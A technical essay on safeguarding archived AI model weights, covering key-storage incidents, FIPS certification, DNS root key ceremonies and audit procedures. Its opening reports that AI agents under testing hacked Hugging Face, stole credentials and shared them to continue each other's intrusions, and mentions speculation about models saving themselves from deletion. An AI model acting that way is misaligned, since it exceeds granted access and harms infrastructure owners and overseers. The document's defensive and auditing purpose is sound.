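OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. According to the report's timeline, the secrets were read at 14:43, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. An archive's module therefore needs to refuse suspicious requests automatically, because an alert can't protect a 32-byte key if people take hours to act on it. Earlier, on 27 June, staff had traced suspicious network activity to the agents but advised that the tests could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

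Most of these details come from OpenAI's own account, although the company says that outside advisers validated its main findings. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their analysis doesn't cover the reading of OpenAI's secrets six days later.

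After the incident, OpenAI moved the saved versions of the models involved to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began "rekeying" the weights, which presumably means encrypting them under new keys. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* says the company encrypted the main model and cut off researchers' access. Neither account explains who holds the new keys, whether they are in hardware modules or what happened to the old ones.

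The earlier list of likely attackers included an AI agent that somebody had given valid credentials, but the agents in this incident found or stole many of theirs. Denying agents standing access to an archive is therefore not enough. The agents also shared what they found, so one could continue where another had stopped. If custodians approve restorations with passwords stored on networked computers, a group of agents might collect enough passwords to meet the quorum. Smartcards that people have to insert by hand would be harder to collect.

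OpenAI attributes this incident to agents trying to complete their tasks, some of which may have been impossible, whereas earlier speculation concerned a model trying to save itself or its predecessors from deletion. An agent under similar pressure to complete a task might look for an archived model simply because an old test result depended on it.

Because the incident happened under test conditions, it is limited evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that in its own later experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Those results offer little reassurance about an outsider who deliberately removes such safeguards, and OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during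 testing before release.

### The cases by type of failure

The table assigns each case to the failure it most resembles. The match is loose where the key was not in a module.

| Failure | Closest case | Control that failed | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | LastPass, 2022 | One engineer's vault contained the keys and the access to the backups | A non-exportable wrapping key and a second approver |
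| Duplication | Storm-0558, 2023 | Unknown; a copy of the key reached the intruders | Isolated key storage; timely retirement would have made the copy useless |
| Restoration | OpenAI, 19 July 2026 | An encrypted signing key was beside the means to decrypt it | Separate storage, and a new signing key after the first theft |
| Misuse in place | DigiNotar, 2011 | Keys were active while an intruder controlled the servers | Short activation periods and approval of each certificate |
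| Loss | IACR, 2025 | Decryption required every trustee's key | A 2-of-3 quorum or a protected backup |

None of these cases involved cloning a module to an unauthorised device or loading an old module backup into a second-hand device. The evidence for those dangers comes from product documentation and reasoning about the designs. The lack of cases doesn't show that either is unlikely, because a careful thief could do both without leaving any sign the owner would notice.

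### Why silent copying leaves no case

Published incidents tend to overrepresent lost keys relative to copied ones. People discover a lost key when they next try to use it, but they may never learn that a thief has copied a key, because the original still works.

The thefts that became public usually involved a visible action afterwards. Storm-0558 had to present forged tokens to Microsoft's servers. Even then, the State Department discovered the intrusion only because it paid for more detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. DigiNotar's intruder produced certificates that were useful only if they appeared on the open internet. A thief can decrypt archived weights offline without doing anything so visible.

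A small calculation shows how weak the absence of known cases is as evidence. Suppose that each theft independently has a probability d of being both discovered and published. The chance that N thefts produce no public case is:

P(no public case) = (1 − d)ᴺ

If each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, ten thefts would leave no public case about 35% of the time. With a 50% chance, that would happen 0.1% of the time. Nobody knows the actual chance for weight archives, but offline use and companies' reluctance to disclose thefts both lower it. Promises to preserve retired models are also recent, so there has been little time for thefts to come to light.

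The published cases are also a poor guide to which organisations are careless. Companies that keep detailed logs find more intrusions than those that keep none, and companies that publish long reports give critics more to examine. Outsiders could easily take a company's lack of records as evidence that it is safe.

Decoys can reveal some thefts that would otherwise go unnoticed. A developer could place a false login credential among the archive's wrapped keys and set an alarm to go off if anyone tries it. This would expose a thief who copies everything and tests each credential, but not one who knows which file to take. OpenAI says it is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems.

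## Certification records and witnessed key ceremonies

Published incidents show how key storage fails, but they don't cover keys that remain in authorised storage. Two long-running records cover ordinary service. The US government lists the cryptographic modules it has certified, and the managers of the DNS, the internet's naming system, have used one very valuable key in front of outside witnesses since 2010. Both records involve the kinds of module an archive would use, though neither concerns model weights.

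### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

To get a certificate, a manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test its module against FIPS 140-3. The laboratory rates separate areas, such as physical security and login, and the lowest rating sets the module's overall level. A programme that NIST runs with the Canadian government then reviews the laboratory's report.

| Level | Physical protection | Login |
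|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary components; software alone can qualify | None required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | By role |
| 3 | A hard opaque case or coating, and circuits that erase the keys when someone opens a cover or door | By individual |
| 4 | Circuits that detect tampering and erase the keys, with protection against extreme temperatures, abnormal voltages and deliberately induced faults | By more than one factor |

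The details for Levels 3 and 4 follow ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024). ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the DNS, compared the levels when it was choosing a new module. ICANN relied partly on a 2009 draft because the final text must be bought and may not be reproduced, so a developer should confirm the finer points with a laboratory.

At both levels, secret keys sent electronically must enter and leave the module encrypted. Keys that people carry by hand may be encrypted or split into components. A module could meet this rule and still permit the wrap-then-decrypt attack.

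A module needs power to erase its keys automatically. ICANN regards active tamper monitoring, which works even when the module is switched off, as the main difference between Level 3 and Level 4, and notes that it depends on a long-life battery. This matters when a module spends years in a safe. A thief who takes a Level 3 module without such a battery can work on it for as long as they like, while the owner of a Level 4 module may lose the key when the battery dies. A developer with good copies elsewhere can more easily accept the risk of losing the key.

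Certification covers side channels less thoroughly. According to ICANN's comparison, the side-channel requirements are mandatory only for single-chip modules, and at Level 3 the laboratory just reviews the manufacturer's documentation. Large modules usually contain several chips, so a Level 3 certificate may be little evidence that a module is free of a leak like EUCLEAK.

### What a certificate covers

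A certificate applies to named versions of the hardware and firmware. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from a company that sells key-management software, advises customers to match the certificate to the exact version they run, not to the product family. For example, only the Luna USB module's newer firmware allows extra cloning domains, so a certificate for the older firmware would not cover this feature, which affects where an archive's keys can go.

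The module also has to run in its approved mode, which excludes some sound algorithms. According to ICANN, the Luna's firmware in early 2024 supported Ed25519 signatures only outside that mode. Yubico recommends Ed25519 to owners worried about EUCLEAK, but a developer who followed that advice on a Luna with that firmware would have had to leave the approved mode.

No certificate covers the customer's own settings. A module certified to Level 4 can still hold an extractable key with wrap-with-trusted unset and let a single person approve a restoration.

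Fixing a flaw changes the firmware, and the new version may wait a long time for its own certificate. NIST's *Modules In Process List* explains that a laboratory's report waits in a queue until reviewers are free. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one Intel module was on this list for at least 341 days from June 2025, including 250 days waiting for the review to start. This case may not be typical, but a developer may have to choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. For an archive, the repaired version is usually the better choice, because a thief can exploit the flaw even if the firmware is certified.

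Manufacturers sometimes advertise a module that a laboratory is still testing. NIST's *IUT List* includes such modules, but the reviewers do not yet have detailed information about them, so an entry shows only that testing has begun.

### The end of FIPS 140-2 certificates

Many modules in service have certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the last of these certificates to its historical list. Federal agencies could use the modules in new systems until that date. ICANN reports that the programme still supports buying and using them for existing systems afterwards.

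A developer whose archive is in an older module therefore doesn't need to move its keys in a hurry, and can buy a spare of the same model. A new archive should start on FIPS 140-3 hardware. An old archive's position is less clear under Barker and Barker's draft, which names FIPS 140-3 for modules that protect stored keys and would outlast many certificates. The change of list doesn't weaken a module, but manufacturers have less reason to repair a product that new customers won't buy.

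### Certified devices that researchers broke

Common Criteria, an international scheme, is the main alternative to FIPS. Its certificates often follow a protection profile, a set of requirements for one type of product. The European profile for modules used by certificate authorities and similar services is EN 419221-5. Evaluators applying it must search for weaknesses as a highly capable attacker would, whereas FIPS laboratories mostly run fixed tests. The profile assumes that the owner controls who can reach the module, so certification gives more assurance about a module in a guarded room than about a stolen one.

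Researchers have broken products that had passed official evaluations, including the ProtectServer that Ledger attacked and the Infineon library vulnerable to EUCLEAK. Certification is less relevant to Biehl and Künnemann's YubiHSM 2 attacks, which exploited unsafe configurations.

ICANN's listed requirements help explain the ProtectServer's memory flaws. They include self-tests, a detailed design and low-level testing by the vendor, but they don't require a laboratory to send millions of malformed commands to the interface. A certificate is therefore good evidence that the module encrypts correctly and resists physical tampering, but not that its firmware is free of memory flaws.

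### The key at the top of the DNS

When a computer looks up a website's address, digital signatures can show that nobody has altered the answer. The signatures form a chain with the root key signing key (KSK) at the top. Resolvers that check the signatures hold the public half of this key. IANA, which is part of ICANN, keeps the private half in modules in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

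About once a quarter, a small group meets at one of the sites to sign the next three months' keys, which takes two or three hours. The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) describes the routine. Participants pass fingerprint and retinal scanners. Outside representatives from around the world open safe-deposit boxes with physical keys, take out smartcards and activate the module, which staff bring from another safe. Afterwards, the module and cards go back into numbered tamper-evident bags.

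Each site has seven of these representatives, known as crypto officers, and any three can activate the module. Seven other people hold credentials for disaster recovery, and five of them must take part. The two quorums suit different purposes. On the assumptions used earlier, with a 5% chance of losing each share and a 2% chance of theft:

| Quorum | Too few shares left | Enough shares stolen |
|---|---|---|
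| 3 of 7, for routine signing | 0.0006% | 0.03% |
| 5 of 7, for recovery | 0.4% | Less than 0.00001% |

IANA needs a quorum to use its signing key every few months, but it may never need the quorum that holds its recovery shares. It therefore makes sense to favour availability for the first quorum and secrecy for the second. A weight archive needs its keys about as rarely as IANA needs its recovery shares, but the archive has promised never to lose those keys.

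The officers' boxes are on IANA's premises, and IANA considered drilling them open during the pandemic. The smartcards' PIN isn't secret, because the ceremony script prints it. *KSK Ceremony 52 Debrief Notes* (Foley, 2024) records that participants asked why the cards had a PIN at all, and staff replied that they relied on physical rather than logical security. The outside quorum therefore can't physically stop a determined owner, but it makes misuse hard to hide, because someone would have to drill boxes, replace numbered bags and explain the camera footage.

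### Scripts, bags and cameras

Other DNS operators follow similar scripts. In Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2014), an administrator reads out the number on the module's bag while an external witness compares it with the number in the previous ceremony's script. Anyone who opened the bag between ceremonies would need an identical bag with the same number to hide this. IANA's staff estimate that they spend about 80% of a ceremony demonstrating this chain of custody.

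The same operator's rules let any participant interrupt when they think something is wrong, and nobody continues until the group agrees on a solution. A witness records any departure from the script on an exception form, according to Packet Clearing House.

IANA publishes much of the evidence. Its page for the August 2026 ceremony, *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, includes the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the signing log, the signing computer's operating system with its hash, and a certificate of destruction for the critical components of two modules. *Root KSK Ceremony 61* includes a separate script and film for the maintenance of the safes in April 2026.

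Small departures from the script are common in key ceremonies. A crypto officer who wrote about ceremony 57 for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, said it was the first in two years without an exception to the script. IANA (2026) reports that the root key passed its sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions in the period to 30 November 2025. These findings are compatible because a witness's form may record a mistyped command as an exception, while an auditor's exception means that a control didn't work as described. A developer that reported many small departures over years of ceremonies would be easier to believe than one that reported none.

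No compromise of the root key is publicly known. Even if every compromise became public, 62 ceremonies without one would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about 5% per ceremony. The record is stronger evidence that people can keep using a heavily guarded key on schedule for 16 years.

### A jammed lock and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before ceremony 40, IANA's staff found during routine maintenance that a failed lock mechanism prevented them from opening one of the safes. The contents were not at risk, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) explains that IANA could have moved the ceremony to its replica site in Virginia. Instead it hired a locksmith, who drilled for 20 hours while staff guarded the room in shifts. The ceremony started about three days late, the first delay in ten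 years.

Two months later the representatives could not travel, so four of them posted their deposit-box keys to California in tamper-evident bags. ICANN staff stood in for them while they watched online. Staff signed nine months of keys instead of three because nobody knew when a normal ceremony would be possible.

For that one day, employees of a single organisation held everything they needed to use the key. The live broadcast and the remote representatives partly made up for the lost independence. An AI developer that did the same in private would have only its own recording. A developer can usually wait instead, because a retired model can stay offline for some months, while the DNS root needs new signatures by a fixed date.

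Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), staff would generate a temporary key in another module and film the event if neither site were accessible. An archive lacks this last resort because a new key can sign new records but can't decrypt weights encrypted under the old key.

### Why a new supplier meant a new key

In April 2023, IANA announced that the maker of its Keyper modules was leaving the business and had no successor product. IANA had chosen the Keyper partly because it was the only suitable device certified at Level 4. Because its design guarded against export, the Keyper offered no way to move the private key to another maker's module, as IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explains.

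IANA went ahead with generating a replacement key on the old modules that month, to keep its options open, and bought spares. It later chose the Thales Luna USB and generated yet another key there. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the history:

| Key | Generated | Signed the root | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSK-2010 | June 2010 | July 2010 to October 2018 | Retired |
| KSK-2017 | October 2016 | October 2018 to October 2026 | Revocation due on 11 January 2027 |
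| KSK-2023 | April 2023 | Never | Abandoned |
| KSK-2024 | April 2024 | Since 11 October 2026 | Active |

The new module is certified at Level 3, or was due to be, while IANA's written practice required Level 4. ICANN argued that its response to a break-in would be the same at either level, so it saw no need for extra controls. That reasoning works for a signing key, which IANA can replace, but not for an archived wrapping key.

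The certificate was still under review in February 2024. ICANN was willing to generate the key without it, provided the certificate was issued before the key began signing more than two years later. An archive does not have that time to wait for a certificate, because its key protects weights from the first day.

ICANN's switch from the Keyper to the Luna also changed the custody rules. The Keyper had separate credentials for authorising staff and for decrypting backups. On the Luna, one domain credential serves both purposes and is identical at the two sites, so ICANN relies on the deposit-box keys to tie each officer to one site. One passage in ICANN's plan allows staff to duplicate a set of credentials at any time, but another rules this out after the first ceremony. A developer would need a firm answer from the manufacturer, because the holders of a duplicate set of cards would be a second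 group of custodians.

Verisign, which signs the root zone day to day with a shorter-lived key, had depended on the same Keyper modules. It planned to move to Thales on 1 July 2025 and prepared to switch back if problems arose, according to its *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*. Both organisations still depend on a single manufacturer, though it is now a different one.

### The October 2026 rollover

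KSK-2024 began signing the root on 11 October 2026. By July, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had already adopted it, according to ICANN. Four days after the change, ICANN declared the switch complete and said it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, Japan's domain registry. The publicly known faults were isolated. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* mentions an administrator whose older mail servers stopped resolving signed domains, and a router whose firmware contained only the previous key.

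IANA plans to destroy KSK-2017 and its Keyper modules during 2027, at one site and then the other. It can do so because nobody will need the old key again. An AI developer would have to re-wrap every data key before destroying an old key.

The rollover took three and a half years from the supplier's notice, partly because millions of machines had to receive the new key. An archive doesn't have to update outside machines, so it could finish in days. It also gets no outside help if something goes wrong, whereas DNS operators noticed faults within a day and reported them in public forums.

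### Auditors at certificate authorities

Certificate authorities usually hold their ceremonies in private, so their rules are a closer model for an AI developer. WebTrust, a set of audit criteria maintained by the accountants' body CPA Canada, is one of the schemes that browser makers accept. It works alongside the Baseline Requirements, which the authorities and browser makers set jointly.

An authority that creates a root key must follow a prepared script. A qualified auditor either attends or watches a video of the whole process, then reports on whether the authority followed its procedures. Backing up or recovering a key requires at least two trusted people in a secured place. Later audits cover periods of up to a year, with no gaps between them.

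Browser makers can stop trusting a certificate authority that doesn't produce these audit reports, which would end its business. Nobody has comparable power over an AI developer's archive. A customer, insurer or regulator could ask for such an audit, but the developer would decide how much to show unless a contract or law specified it.

### Holding a ceremony in private

An AI developer could copy most of IANA's routine without broadcasting it. The script can name each key by its identifier, and a witness from another organisation can check bag numbers against the previous record without learning the key. The developer could also publish a hash of the complete record on the day of the ceremony, so that an auditor who later received the record could confirm that nobody had edited it since. A hash can't reveal a ceremony that the developer never recorded, and bag numbers and the module's own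 log are better evidence of one.

Anyone can check IANA's root signatures against the public half of the key signing key (KSK), so a substituted key would fail at once. This safeguard is harder to reproduce with a symmetric wrapping key, which has no public half, so witnesses to a restoration have to rely on a trial decryption of the model's test file instead.

If chain-of-custody checks take 80% of a three-hour ceremony, the work on the key takes 36 minutes. Separate ceremonies for 20 models would take 60 hours, while one session with a single set of checks would take a little over 14. Generating the keys together is a reasonable way to save time, but restoring them together would expose 20 models when somebody needed only one. IANA limits its exposure by planning for only one key in each module. Under that plan, with two modules at each of two sites, an archive of 20 models would need 80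 modules, so most developers would probably put several keys in each module and rely on separate approvals.

Regular ceremonies also give IANA's staff practice that an archive's custodians won't get from restorations alone. IANA's staff found the jammed lock because they had a ceremony the next day. If an archive's safe stays shut for five years, its lock could fail in the first month without anyone knowing.

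## Tests an auditor can run

An auditor can find a jammed lock and most other hidden faults in an archive by trying each control before anyone needs it. Payment companies already accept this kind of inspection for the keys that protect customers' PINs. Their assessors have to fill in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Template for Report on Compliance* (2019), which pairs each rule with procedures for checking it. The template is for version 3.0 of the card industry's PIN rules. Version 3.1 has since followed, according to the Council's *Just Released Version 3.1 of the PCI PIN Security Standard*.

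No AI developer is known to have published a comparable plan for model weights. The tests below use methods from the card industry, along with others for cloning, rollback and attestation.

### Before the first test

The auditor first needs the developer's policy in writing, because a setting can be wrong only in relation to a rule. Take the archive described earlier, in which W is the wrapping key for the models and T is the trusted key that protects the archive copy of W. A policy based on Focardi and Luccio's five rules might require these settings:

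| Attribute | W | T |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Set since creation | Set since creation |
| Extractable | Set, because the archive stores a wrapped copy | Never set |
| Wrap-with-trusted | Set since creation | Not needed |
| Decrypt | Set | Never set |
| Encrypt | Unset once the developer stops wrapping new data keys | Never set |
| Wrap | Never set | Set |
| Unwrap | Never set | Set only during a restoration |
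| Trusted | Never set | Set by the security officer |

The auditor uses a dummy key for any attempt that could expose a key, and a separate test module for any attempt that could damage a real key or module. For example, setting the decrypt attribute on T would weaken the archive, and some modules erase their keys after several failed logins.

A result from a test module applies to the archive only if the test module matches the archive's own module. A script should compare their settings, and the auditor should compare the model, hardware version and firmware version. The PCI Security Standards Council has assessors check the same details against the module's certificate.

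Every test that ends in a refusal also needs a control. A module might refuse to wrap a dummy key because a password has expired rather than because of the export rule. The auditor should therefore run a permitted operation from the same account just before and just after the forbidden one.

### Export

| Claim | Procedure | Expected result | What a failure means | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
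| Every key has the attributes in the policy | A script reads all attributes of all keys in every module and compares them with the policy | No differences | Someone may already have exported the key | What the changeable attributes were last year |
| The module generated the key and never allowed its export | Verify the manufacturer's signed attestation | The signatures are valid, the statement is about the right key, and both fields agree with the claim | The key may have existed outside a module | Whether another module holds a copy |
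| The module refuses forbidden exports, and staff hear of the attempt | Try to export a dummy key by each known route | The module refuses every attempt, and an alert reaches a named person in the promised time | Real keys can leave the same way, or an intruder can keep trying unnoticed | Flaws that nobody has found in the firmware |
| Only the security officer can mark a wrapping key as trusted | Try from every type of account on the test module, then list all trusted keys in production | Only the security officer succeeds, and each trusted key appears in a ceremony record | Someone could have exported every key that accepts a trusted wrapping key | Whether someone created a trusted key and later deleted it |

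To test export, the auditor can make the same calls as the intruder in the formal analysis. The auditor first tries to read the dummy key's value, then to wrap the key under an ordinary key. Next, the auditor wraps it under T, which should work, and asks the module to decrypt the result with T, which the module should refuse. Finally, the auditor imports the wrapped copy with a request to leave wrap-with-trusted unset. This tests the re-import gap, which the proof does not cover on a real module.

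Focardi and Luccio's rule is that the security officer marks only keys made by key managers as trusted. A module can't enforce this rule, so the auditor has to compare each trusted key with the record of who made it. The auditor should also confirm that the security officer's login requires two people, since one dishonest officer can defeat the scheme.

Standard attributes may not show every way a key can be exported. Thales' *Additional attribute types* describes the CKA_EXPORT setting, which lets users create keys that can leave the module under a master key even though "extractable" is false. A script that read only the standard attribute would pass such a key. Entrust's modules keep a separate access control list for each key, and according to Entrust, the ExportAsPlain permission in that list shows the key's export status. The script therefore also has to read the manufacturer's own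 settings and permissions.

### Attestation as evidence

A script usually reads attributes through a host computer, and malware on that computer could change the answers. An attestation is better evidence because the module signs it. Google Cloud's *Verifying attestations* explains how to check one for a key in its hardware service:

1. The auditor downloads the attestation and two chains of certificates, one from Google and one from the module's manufacturer.
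2. The auditor checks the signatures in each chain, from the attestation up to a root certificate.
3. The auditor hashes the key's full name and compares the result with part of the key-ID field. Without this step, staff could present a valid attestation for a different key.
4. The auditor reads the fields that show whether the key is extractable and whether the module generated or imported it.

The auditor should get the root certificates separately from the files under test, because an impostor could supply forged files with root certificates to match. It also helps to verify the files without the manufacturer's software. Securosys, for example, shows customers how to verify its attestations with OpenSSL, a widely used open-source program.

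An old attestation remains good evidence for some attributes. Once a key is marked non-extractable, PKCS#11 doesn't let anyone reverse that, so an attestation from the day the key was created can be enough to show that it is still marked non-extractable. Users can change the wrap and decrypt attributes at any time, so the auditor needs a current reading of those.

Many archives will lack this evidence for the wrapping key, which is normally an AES key, because some manufacturers attest only to public-key pairs. According to Thales' *cmu getpkc*, the Luna issues confirmations only for non-extractable RSA and elliptic-curve keys. Thales' *Verifying HSM Authenticity or Key Attestation* adds quantum-resistant keys on newer firmware. Fortanix, another key-management supplier, attests to certain types of public-key pair. But Microsoft attests to symmetric keys in Azure Managed HSM, and Google's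 attestation has a code for AES keys.

Some products offer no key attestation. The PKI Consortium's *Remote key attestation*, an undated comparison from an industry group concerned with digital certificates, lists AWS CloudHSM, AWS's key-management service and Utimaco's CryptoServer among them. Products change, so the auditor should ask the supplier before accepting that a product has none.

On a Luna, the auditor can still test whether the module is genuine. The auditor chooses a phrase, the module signs it with a temporary RSA key, and software checks the certificate chain back to Thales' root certificate. This test provides no information about the AES key in the same module. To learn where that key came from, the auditor has to attend its generation or examine a recording of it, as WebTrust auditors do for certificate authorities. The PKI Consortium also mentions a formal audit of key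 generation as an alternative to attestation.

Thales doesn't support its authenticity test or its key confirmations on modules that let customers run their own code. If staff say the test isn't available, the auditor should ask whether they have enabled the custom-code feature. Ledger's researchers used a similar feature to inspect the module they later broke.

Restoration can also erase part of a key's history. According to Thales' *Key Attribute Defaults*, the module sets the "always sensitive" and "never extractable" attributes to false for any key unwrapped into it. These attributes therefore can't distinguish a properly restored key from one that was once extractable or not marked sensitive. The auditor should collect the attestation or attribute record before the developer archives the key. A trial decryption can later show that the restored key is the same one.

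Even a perfect attestation doesn't rule out cloning. Google Cloud infers that a key created in its service has never been stored unencrypted outside "an HSM", and Thales's confirmation covers only keys that can't exist outside "a Luna HSM". Both statements would still be true if the module had copied the key to another of the same make. An Entrust attestation helps narrow the search for copies because, according to Entrust's *Verifying an attestation bundle*, it gives the serial number of the module that generated the key and shows whether key recovery is enabled. If recovery is enabled, the auditor has to count the administrators' cards as well as the operators' cards.

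### Why a sample of keys is not enough

Suppose an archive has 400 keys and an auditor checks a random sample by hand. If 5% of the keys were misconfigured, the chance that n of them would all look correct is about:

P(all correct) = 0.95ⁿ

For n = 59 this is 4.8%, so an auditor who checks 59 keys and finds them all correct can claim 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the keys are misconfigured. The formula slightly overstates the sample needed because it assumes the auditor could pick the same key twice. An exact calculation for 400 keys gives a sample of 55.

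In an archive of 400 keys, a failure rate below 5% could still mean 19 bad keys, and a thief needs only one. If there is a single bad key, a random sample of 59 has only a 15% chance of including it. For a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to check 380 keys.

| Keys checked | Chance of finding any fault if 20 keys are bad | If 5 are bad | If 1 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 96% | 55% | 15% |
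| 200 | Almost 100% | 97% | 50% |
| 380 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

A script can read the attributes of all 400 keys faster than an auditor can check 59 by hand, so there is no good reason to sample them.

Sampling is reasonable for slower work, such as opening sealed bags and comparing their contents with paper records. The auditor should choose the sample, because staff might choose the tidiest records. The PCI Security Standards Council requires assessors to explain how they selected their samples. The auditor can sensibly examine every archived key with an unusual history, such as an import, a past restoration or a custodian's departure, and a random selection of the rest.

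### Copying

| Claim | Procedure | Expected result | What a failure means | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inventory lists every module, backup, card and share | Find each listed item, then look for items that are not on the list | The inventory and the objects match in both directions | A usable copy may be outside the developer's control | Copies that never entered any record |
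| Keys can't move outside the cloning domain | Try to clone a dummy key to a genuine module with a different domain | The modules refuse, and no copy appears on the target | A spare module of the same make could receive real keys | Whether someone else knows the domain secret |
| Old hardware and cloud snapshots hold no forgotten keys | Follow each serial number and snapshot from its first record to its destruction | Each has a current location or a witnessed record of destruction | Someone may have kept every key that the device or snapshot held | What someone copied before the destruction |

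Searching for unlisted items matters more than confirming the listed ones, because an unauthorised copy is unlikely to be on the list. Purchase records are a good place to start. For example, invoices might show that the developer bought seven modules, while the inventory lists six: four in service, one in a safe and one with a signed certificate of destruction. The inventory looks complete, but the seventh module may have gone back to the manufacturer for repair with its keys still inside.

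In the cloud, the auditor has to list backups in every account and region, and check the provider's logs for backups that staff have copied, restored or deleted. The auditor also has to inventory any cluster made from one of those backups, because on AWS it could still exchange keys with the original cluster.

The cloning test needs a control, which is an approved module that accepts the dummy key. Staff then delete both copies of the dummy key. A partition on newer Luna firmware can have several cloning domains, so the auditor should also read the full list.

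Where cards and shares are kept matters as much as how many there are. The PCI Security Standards Council requires each custodian's share to be kept in a separate secure container that only that custodian and any designated backup can open. Separate envelopes in one safe don't meet the rule, and neither does a desk drawer with an ordinary furniture lock. If a share is on a token with a PIN, only the token's owner or designated backup may have both the token and the PIN.

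Assessors also look at reporting lines. Under the same rules, custodians who together can assemble a key must not all report directly to the same person, although small organisations have some leeway. A 3-of-5 quorum offers little protection against a manager who can give orders to three of the custodians. An archive's auditor could check for this in a few minutes with a staff chart.

The card industry has a useful way to check that old keys have been destroyed. The assessor picks a sample of keys the company says it has destroyed, reads the destruction logs, and then searches the places where the keys were kept. Someone who held no part of the key must have witnessed its destruction and signed a statement. Barker and Barker suggest keeping a record of a destroyed key's identifier, type and period of use.

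### Restoration

| Claim | Procedure | Expected result | What a failure means | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few custodians can't restore a key | With a 3-of-5 quorum, try two cards on the test module, then add a third | Two cards fail and three work | Fewer people than the policy requires can restore a key | Whether one person can get hold of three cards |
| A stale backup can't undo later decisions | Back up the test module, delete an account and raise the number of approvers, then ask staff to put the backup into service | Staff reject it or correct both settings first | Dismissed staff or old rules could return | What would happen with a backup that staff don't know about |
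| A destroyed key stays destroyed | Destroy a dummy key, then request its restoration from a backup that still contains it | Custodians find it on the list of destroyed keys and refuse | The developer's reports of deletion may be false | Whether copies of real destroyed keys survive |
| A key can go only to an approved module | Offer custodians a genuine module that is not on the inventory | They refuse before loading anything | An insider could supply a module of their own | Whether a thief could load a stolen backup without the custodians |
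| Authorised staff can restore a key in time | Run one complete drill | The test file decrypts, and staff then remove the key within the promised time | The developer may be unable to keep its promise to preserve models | Whether the other cards and backups work |

The auditor should record who or what refused each request. A module may accept a stale backup, as in the earlier January-to-June example, and the refusal may then depend on one custodian remembering the new rules. That is a much weaker safeguard than a signed list that every custodian must consult. The auditor can distinguish the two by repeating the test with different custodians and no warning.

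The authorised drill should start with a written request and end with the removal of the key. Suppose the auditor submits the request at 9 am on Monday, the approvers sign by 3 pm, and three custodians meet at the safe at 10 am on Tuesday. They decrypt the test file at 11.10 and remove the key at 11.40. The drill has taken 26 hours and 40 minutes, so the developer passes if it expects to restore an archived key within two days. If the drill takes only ten minutes, the auditor should check whether one person had everything needed to restore the key.

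One drill with a 3-of-5 quorum tests only three cards. A second drill could use the other two and one of the first three, so that the two drills test all five.

Staff should run the drill with the card readers and software kept with the archive. Barker and Barker list old software and hardware that is no longer available among the failures an organisation should plan for, and a drill on a current laptop wouldn't reveal that problem. After the drill, the auditor should confirm that the archived copy is still there and that the working copy has been deleted, including from any automatic backup made in the meantime.

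### Matching logs to approvals

The auditor compares the module's log with the signed requests and the safe's records, because the log shows what someone did but not whether they had permission. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PTS PIN Technical FAQs* (2021) lists the minimum contents of a handwritten key-management log: the date and time, the object, the purpose, the names and signatures of those involved, and any bag and device numbers. Electronic logs need similar details and cryptographic protection against changes.

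With these details, the auditor can follow one restoration through all the records. The key's identifier in the module's log should match the one in the request. The custodians who signed the request should be the ones who opened the safe, and the bag number should match the one recorded at the previous opening.

Counters can reveal operations that the written records omit. Suppose a module counts its decryptions, and the total has risen from 1,204 to 1,251 since the last audit. The approved work was:

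- Two restorations, each of which decrypted one test file's data key and one model's data key, for a total of 4
- Two routine checks of 20 test files, for a total of 40

That accounts for 44 of the 47 decryptions. The other three may be retries after a software error, or someone may have unwrapped three models' data keys. The auditor should ask for the log entries before accepting either explanation.

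Gaps in the log's entry numbers are a similar warning. If entries jump from 5,310 to 5,318, seven are missing. The module may have overwritten them when its memory filled up, or an administrator may have deleted them. A copy of the log on a system that the archive's operators can't edit could show which happened. A counter that has returned to zero suggests a reset or a replacement module, and the maintenance records should show which.

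Besides the module's logs, the auditor should examine access to the storage that holds the archive's wrapped data keys and ciphertext. Barker and Barker recommend making access to encrypted keys and key shares traceable too, since a thief may collect these long before trying to use them. Three unexplained decryptions are much more serious if there was also an unexplained 2 TB download from that storage.

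### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

Copying a key doesn't change its value, attributes or behaviour, so an auditor can't tell from the key itself whether it has been copied. The auditor can only look for traces that copying would have left elsewhere, and a thief may not have left any.

A constructed example shows how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 4% chance that someone has copied a key, and that the tests would reveal a copy 60% of the time. The tests find nothing. If they never raise a false alarm, the chance that a copy exists falls to:

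(0.04 × 0.4) / (0.04 × 0.4 + 0.96) = 1.6%

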